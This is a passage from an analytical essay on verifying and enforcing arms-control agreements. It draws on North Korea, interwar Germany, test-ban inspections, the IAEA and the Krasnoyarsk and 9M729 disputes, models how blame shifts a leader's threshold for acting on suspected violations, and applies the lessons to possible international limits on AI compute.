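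The physical results favour the deal. Lawrence calculates that by the time it collapsed, North Korea had given up more than 98 percent of its emerging capacity to make plutonium. North Korea also never finished the two larger reactors. If they had run for only two of the deal's eight years, the complex could have made enough plutonium for about sixty bombs. The evidence about intentions is weaker. North Korea's behaviour followed the progress of the reactor project, as it would if the regime was responding to American commitment. But a regime that planned to cheat would also have had reason to keep the benefits coming.

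The American response in 2002 is harder to defend than the original bargain. The United States ended a deal that was still blocking the faster route to a bomb, plutonium, because it suspected North Korea of making progress on the slower one, uranium. Critics could fairly object to supplying oil to a government that was breaking its word. But the administration could have withheld new benefits while it argued with North Korea over the enrichment evidence, and tried to keep the inspectors at Yongbyon and the fuel rods in storage.

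## Political cost and the standard of proof

American officials had evidence of North Korea's uranium purchases in 2002 but no good plan for acting on it. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had warned of this problem in *After Detection* (Iklé, 1961). He thought governments focused too much on catching violators and too little on how to respond. In his view, a state won't be deterred from cheating if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

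In the inspection game without false alarms, the enforcer must respond to at least one diversion in three to make the suspect comply. If it acts on 40 percent of the diversions it detects, it therefore needs to detect about 83 percent of all diversions. If it acts on only 30 percent, it can't deter diversion even if it detects every one.

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) sets out why Iklé expected governments to hesitate to respond to violations. The injured government may care more about its long-term policies than about a violation that has already happened. People around the world soon forget a violation. Sanctions are hard to sustain, and they work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. An international organisation can help keep up the pressure, but the violator can also exploit the organisation's weaknesses.

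A military response that only restores the balance that would have existed without the agreement leaves the cheat no worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé described this bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He thought deterrence required punishment beyond that, and that an enforcer had to show it would accept higher military spending and a more dangerous competition.

This objection is weaker when the violator values the agreement. In Gan's model, if the leader catches a violation in time, the follower does much worse in the renewed race than it would have done by complying. The threat to resume the race is therefore a real deterrent, provided the follower believes the leader will carry it out.

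### Germany under the Versailles Treaty

Iklé's article refers to the Disarmament Conference of the 1930s, and interwar Germany fits his argument closely. The Versailles Treaty of 1919 allowed Germany a small army but no air force or submarines. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes how successive German governments evaded these limits. German companies developed submarines for Spain, Turkey and Finland, and the army secretly trained pilots and tank officers in the Soviet Union. When Allied inspectors found a violation, Germany complied as little as it could and played down the rest. Hitler later discouraged a response by exaggerating his military strength.

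Britain wanted a stable Germany and considered most individual violations of the Treaty of Versailles unimportant. France took each one seriously, but after its occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 it felt unable to act without Britain. When the two jointly threatened to occupy German territory, or to prolong existing occupations, Germany gave way on some points. By 1927 Britain and France were both tired of enforcing the treaty. In March 1935 Hitler openly renounced its military limits. Britain and France protested, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy about a third the size of Britain's. Better intelligence would have made little difference by then, because Hitler had announced the violation himself.

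In a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, Koch and colleagues found that deterrence failed in all four cases they examined. They acknowledge that they chose only cases in which somebody had cheated, so the study is better evidence about how governments respond to violations than about how often agreements prevent them.

### How blame moves the threshold

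A government may hesitate because it wants to protect its country or its own position. Political cost is the standing or support that leaders lose at home, with allies or in an institution because of a decision, apart from the decision's material effect. It can make a leader more or less willing to strike.

In the example with no covert option, a strike beats accommodation when the probability of diversion is above 0.43. Suppose a prime minister expects to lose a further 40 units if she strikes by mistake, through resignations, lost votes and angry allies. Or suppose she expects to lose 60 units if she tolerates a suspect that turns out to be guilty. Her thresholds are then:

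| Blame the leader expects | Extra loss from striking an innocent state | Loss avoided by striking a guilty one | Threshold for a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 | 0.43 |
| 40 for a mistaken strike | 100 | 80 | 0.56 |
| 60 for a missed diversion | 60 | 140 | 0.30 |
| Both | 100 | 140 | 0.42 |

An alarm from the strong source raised the probability of diversion to 0.47. At that probability, the public's expected loss is 41.2 from a strike and 47 from accommodation, but a leader who fears only blame for a mistaken strike would hold back. At a probability of 0.35, the expected loss is 46 from a strike and 35 from accommodation, but a leader who fears only blame for a missed diversion would strike. A leader who fears both kinds of blame would decide much as the public would want, because the two fears nearly cancel out.

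Blame for the two mistakes is unlikely to cancel out in practice, because the mistakes come to light at different speeds. Journalists may reach the ruins of an innocent data centre within days, while a hidden project may surface only after the leader has left office. If a missed diversion has a one in four chance of coming to light while she can still be blamed for it, the expected blame falls from 60 units to 15 and her threshold rises to 0.51. A recent failure to detect a threat can push the other way, as when intelligence agencies that had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991 overestimated them in 2002.

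Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, was unusually open about such a calculation. In November 1936 he told the House of Commons that he could think of nothing that would have made losing the election more certain than asking voters earlier to support rearmament against Germany. Defeat would have hurt Baldwin badly, but it would have harmed Britain far less than being unprepared for war.

Leaders who have staked their reputations on an agreement have another reason to hold back. In the foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), also from the National Institute for Public Policy, Keith Payne claims that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. If a leader loses 20 units by admitting that the agreement has failed, whether or not the suspect is guilty, her threshold for a strike rises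 from 0.43 to 0.57. Payne and Dodge want governments to stake less political prestige on agreements so that they have less need to pretend the agreements are working.

Some blame is useful because a leader who never has to face the families of the people killed in a mistaken strike may put its harm at much less than 60, and the fear of losing office can make up the difference. Angering allies can also do material harm if they then stop supplying intelligence or enforcing an embargo.

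### How much verification is enough

Governments make a similar judgement about risk before they sign an agreement, when they decide how much undetected cheating they can tolerate. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

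Daley points out that no seismologist had worked out either number of visits, three or seven. Suppose one of 20 suspicious tremors in a year was a secret test. Three visits chosen at random would find it 15 percent of the time, and seven would find it 35 percent of the time. With three visits, the loss from being caught would have to be about 5.7 times the gain from testing to deter the test. With seven, it would have to be about 1.9 times the gain. The extra visits would help, but whether either number was enough depended on how badly Moscow wanted to test and what Washington would do if it caught a test.

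Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how both sides of the American debate used this uncertainty. A state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and argued that any chance of evasion was unacceptable. Supporters emphasised how hard it would be to dig such a cavity and hide the work. The method was real, but the science didn't determine how much risk of evasion to accept.

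The usual compromise is to ask whether a government would detect serious cheating in time to respond. According to a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the Carter administration applied this test to SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The administration conceded that some cheating might go unnoticed but said it would discover in time any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance. Governments still have to decide what counts as large enough. Satellites that reliably find sites with 10,000 chips might be adequate for Plan A but would be useless by themselves for the MIRI draft.

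Demands for better verification may not be sincere. In his 1985 book on verification for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Allan Krass doubted that verification was the main obstacle to Cold War agreements, although the official records suggest it was. He thought some of the concern was a convenient way to prolong negotiations and block limits that a government didn't want anyway. An outsider can test whether a demand is sincere by asking what evidence would satisfy the objector, and checking whether the demand changes once the other side meets it.

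Daley expects the same dispute over compute, where it could become a worsening cycle. If a state fears espionage, it gives inspectors less access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of espionage. Better AI analysis can speed up the cycle, because the software that detects a prohibited training run can also infer a laboratory's schedule from its compliance records.

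He proposes that the parties test monitoring methods together before their positions harden, measure what information each method leaks, and have a panel they both trust report how often each method fails. The nearest precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods later used to verify the 1996 nuclear test ban. Joint testing would help expose false technical objections, but AI changes too fast for the work to take twenty years. It would also be of little use against opponents who reject the agreement for other reasons.

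### Publishing evidence without losing the source

After an alarm, a leader can reduce the political cost of acting by showing others the evidence. Iklé thought the public would have to see that evidence as authoritative and impartial. But publishing a photograph or an intercepted message can reveal to the suspect how the enforcer got it. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that fear of such exposure often stops states from revealing what they know about nuclear violations.

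The strong source in the earlier example was worth 7.5 units when the probability of diversion was 0.30. Suppose an embargo by allies would save the enforcer 20 units, and publishing the evidence would certainly destroy the source. Publishing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of an embargo by more than 37.5 percentage points. If the enforcer could instead show the evidence privately to a treaty body, with a one-in-five chance of losing the source, an increase of 7.5 points would be enough.

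Carnegie and Carson propose giving intelligence to an international organisation that protects secrets well. It can examine the intelligence, send inspectors to check it, and publish a conclusion without revealing the source. In February 1993 the United States showed the IAEA's Board satellite pictures of North Korea's suspected waste sites in a closed session, which helped win support for inspecting them. Carnegie and Carson find that when the agency became better at shielding intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The second finding is less certain, because many other things affect how many states build secret facilities. Their book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, extends the argument to commercial secrets, which would matter just as much in a data centre.

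When inspectors rely on intelligence from states, those with large intelligence services gain influence because they choose which suspicions to pass on. The accused state can also be asked to answer documents it can't examine, as Iran complained for years. Sharing intelligence can also damage the inspectors' claim to be neutral, as happened in 1999 when newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both agencies and inspectors but considers it critical to verification.

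Even good evidence may not persuade governments that would rather not act. Roberts notes that several American accusations failed to convince allies, including the claim that a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which the United States bombed in 1998, was involved in weapons work. He adds that other governments may find it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in a punishment.

An enforcer may also stay silent to protect the agreement. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken a regime, because other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by it. This explanation of official silence is more flattering to the enforcer than Payne's, but outsiders can't easily tell which one is true.

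### Who has to be convinced

Courts already have names for different standards of proof, and the threshold formula gives a rough idea of what they imply. In a civil case, where a mistake in either direction is about equally bad, the threshold is one half. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is $10/11$, or 91 percent. No fixed standard would suit every response to diversion, because a mistaken inspection does far less harm than a mistaken strike. What counts as enough proof also depends on who decides:

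| Who decides | Evidence required | Speed | Who can block action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single government | Enough for its own leaders, who can rely on secret sources | Days to months | The leader, and sometimes the legislature |
| A coalition | Enough for the most reluctant member whose help it needs | Weeks to years | Any member with essential bases, money or suppliers |
| A treaty body | Findings that inspectors can defend before all the members | Months to years | A majority of the members, or one state with a veto |

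Suppose three allies share the same intelligence and material interests, but their voters blame them differently, so their thresholds for a strike are 0.30, 0.43 and 0.56. If each can act alone, the first strike comes at 0.30. Majority rule raises the threshold to 0.43, and unanimity to 0.56. If the probability after an alarm is 0.47, the coalition strikes under majority rule but not under unanimity.

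Voting can also correct mistakes, provided the members have separate sources. Suppose five states each have an 80 percent chance of recognising a real diversion and a 10 percent chance of wrongly accusing an innocent state:

| Rule for acting | Chance of acting on a real diversion | Chance of acting against an innocent state |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state is convinced | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| Three of the five are convinced | 94% | 0.9% |
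| All five are convinced | 33% | 0.001% |

A majority does much better than a single state on both counts, because its members are unlikely to all make the same mistake. The advantage disappears if all five rely on one source, as many governments did with Curveball.

Koch and colleagues conclude that bilateral agreements are generally easier to enforce than multilateral ones. Fewer governments have to agree, but when one party accuses the other, the agreement has no third member to give an opinion.

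### From inspectors to the Security Council

The IAEA shows how a treaty body can act on suspicion. Inspectors report to the director general, who reports to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board can call on the state to correct the problem and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. Under the agency's standard inspection agreement, the Board can refer a case if the agency is unable to verify that the state hasn't diverted nuclear material, even without finding that it has. This makes it easier to act against a state that obstructs inspectors, but it also means a referral isn't proof of a weapons programme.

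The Board usually needs only a majority to act, while the Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. The two countries most likely to be suspected of breaking a compute-limit agreement are among those five, so a treaty body that relied on the Council for enforcement could never enforce the agreement against either of them.

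An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and the Council imposed its first sanctions more than four years later, in December 2006. The Board had found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate a settlement. By comparison, a leader in Gan's model has at most twelve months before a cheating follower catches up.

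Al-Kibar allows a direct comparison of the two routes. Israel bombed the building about six months after it obtained the photographs. The IAEA concluded in May 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared, and the Board referred Syria to the Council the next month by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. The inspectors had less evidence because Syria had cleared the ruins and restricted their access, but the Council took no action even after they reached the right conclusion.

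The parties can avoid some of this delay by agreeing on the consequences in advance. Daley suggests more intrusive inspections and the suspension of market access. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further by preventing a veto from blocking the penalty. If a party reported serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China couldn't veto the sanctions' return, but they refused to recognise it, and there was no way under the procedure to make them enforce the sanctions.

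A treaty body's finding may help a leader who acts alone, even if she already knew everything in it. Suppose it halves the blame for a mistaken strike, because she can say the inspectors shared her belief. Her threshold for striking then falls from 0.56 to 0.50. Inspectors have reason to word their findings carefully, since a sentence meant to describe missing records could make an attack politically easier.

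Diversion by itself is not an armed attack, so an enforcer could not normally justify a strike as self-defence and would need the Council's approval. Without that approval, it can still take countermeasures, suspending some of its own obligations towards the violator to make the violator comply again. These must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and the enforcer usually has to demand compliance first. If the suspect turns out to be innocent, the enforcer has itself broken the law.

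Courts can demand more certainty than governments do. In 1988 the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms after a mine damaged one of its warships. In 2003 the International Court of Justice called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine highly suggestive but not conclusive, and rejected the American claim of self-defence.

### Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729

Two Cold War treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union show how slowly a government may act even when confident that the other side has cheated.

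| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 cruise missile |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | July 1983, at least a year after construction probably began | Tests from 2008; the United States suspected a breach by the end of 2011 |
| Accusation | January 1984 ("almost certainly" a violation); February 1985, without the qualification | Privately in May 2013; publicly in July 2014 |
| Response | The United States demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar and held up a new arms treaty | Talks, then limited sanctions in December 2017 and notice of withdrawal in February 2019 |
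| Outcome | The Soviet Union promised to destroy it in September 1989 and admitted the breach in October | The treaty ended in August 2019, and Russia kept the missile |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and faced northeast across Soviet territory. One of its buildings was about 80 metres high, so it was hard to hide. Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking objects in space, but its design and position didn't suit that purpose.

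American allies doubted that the violation was serious. According to Koch and colleagues, the Soviet government had expected the United States to find the radar and had assumed that the response would be tolerable, which is the calculation Iklé had described. The Soviet government misjudged the response. Two American administrations insisted for six years that the radar be completely dismantled, and they refused to conclude a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while it stood. Koch and colleagues also think the outcome depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted better relations.

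This case counts against Payne's claim that Washington prefers to overlook violations. It also shows that waiting sometimes does little harm, because the radar never entered service. The United States could photograph the unfinished building and would have seen any preparation to switch the radar on. An enforcer could safely wait in the same way while a data centre was half-built, but not once it was training a model.

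The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had tested the 9M729 missile. Russia first fired it well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Neither test looked like a violation by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a prohibited range. A state could likewise split a prohibited training run between several sites, each staying below the computing limit.

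For years the United States didn't name the missile in public, and Russia denied that it existed. The Obama administration considered economic and military measures in 2015 but took none publicly, according to Koch and colleagues. In March 2017 an American general confirmed that Russia had deployed the missile. After an American official identified it as the 9M729 that November, Russia acknowledged the missile but said that its range was legal. Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty with a missile-defence launcher in Romania.

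In December 2018 the NATO allies declared that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and the United States gave it 60 days to comply. In January Russia displayed what it said was the disputed missile's launcher and claimed a range of 480 kilometres, but observers couldn't determine the missile's range from a parked launcher. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

Both disputes were essentially between two governments, so the number of parties doesn't explain why only one ended in compliance. Moscow gave up an unfinished radar because it wanted a treaty and better relations. In 2019 it had a finished missile, and the United States had less to offer. Withdrawal freed the United States to build missiles of its own, and it tested one sixteen days later. In Iklé's terms, that was a restorative measure, and it came more than two years after Russia had deployed the 9M729.
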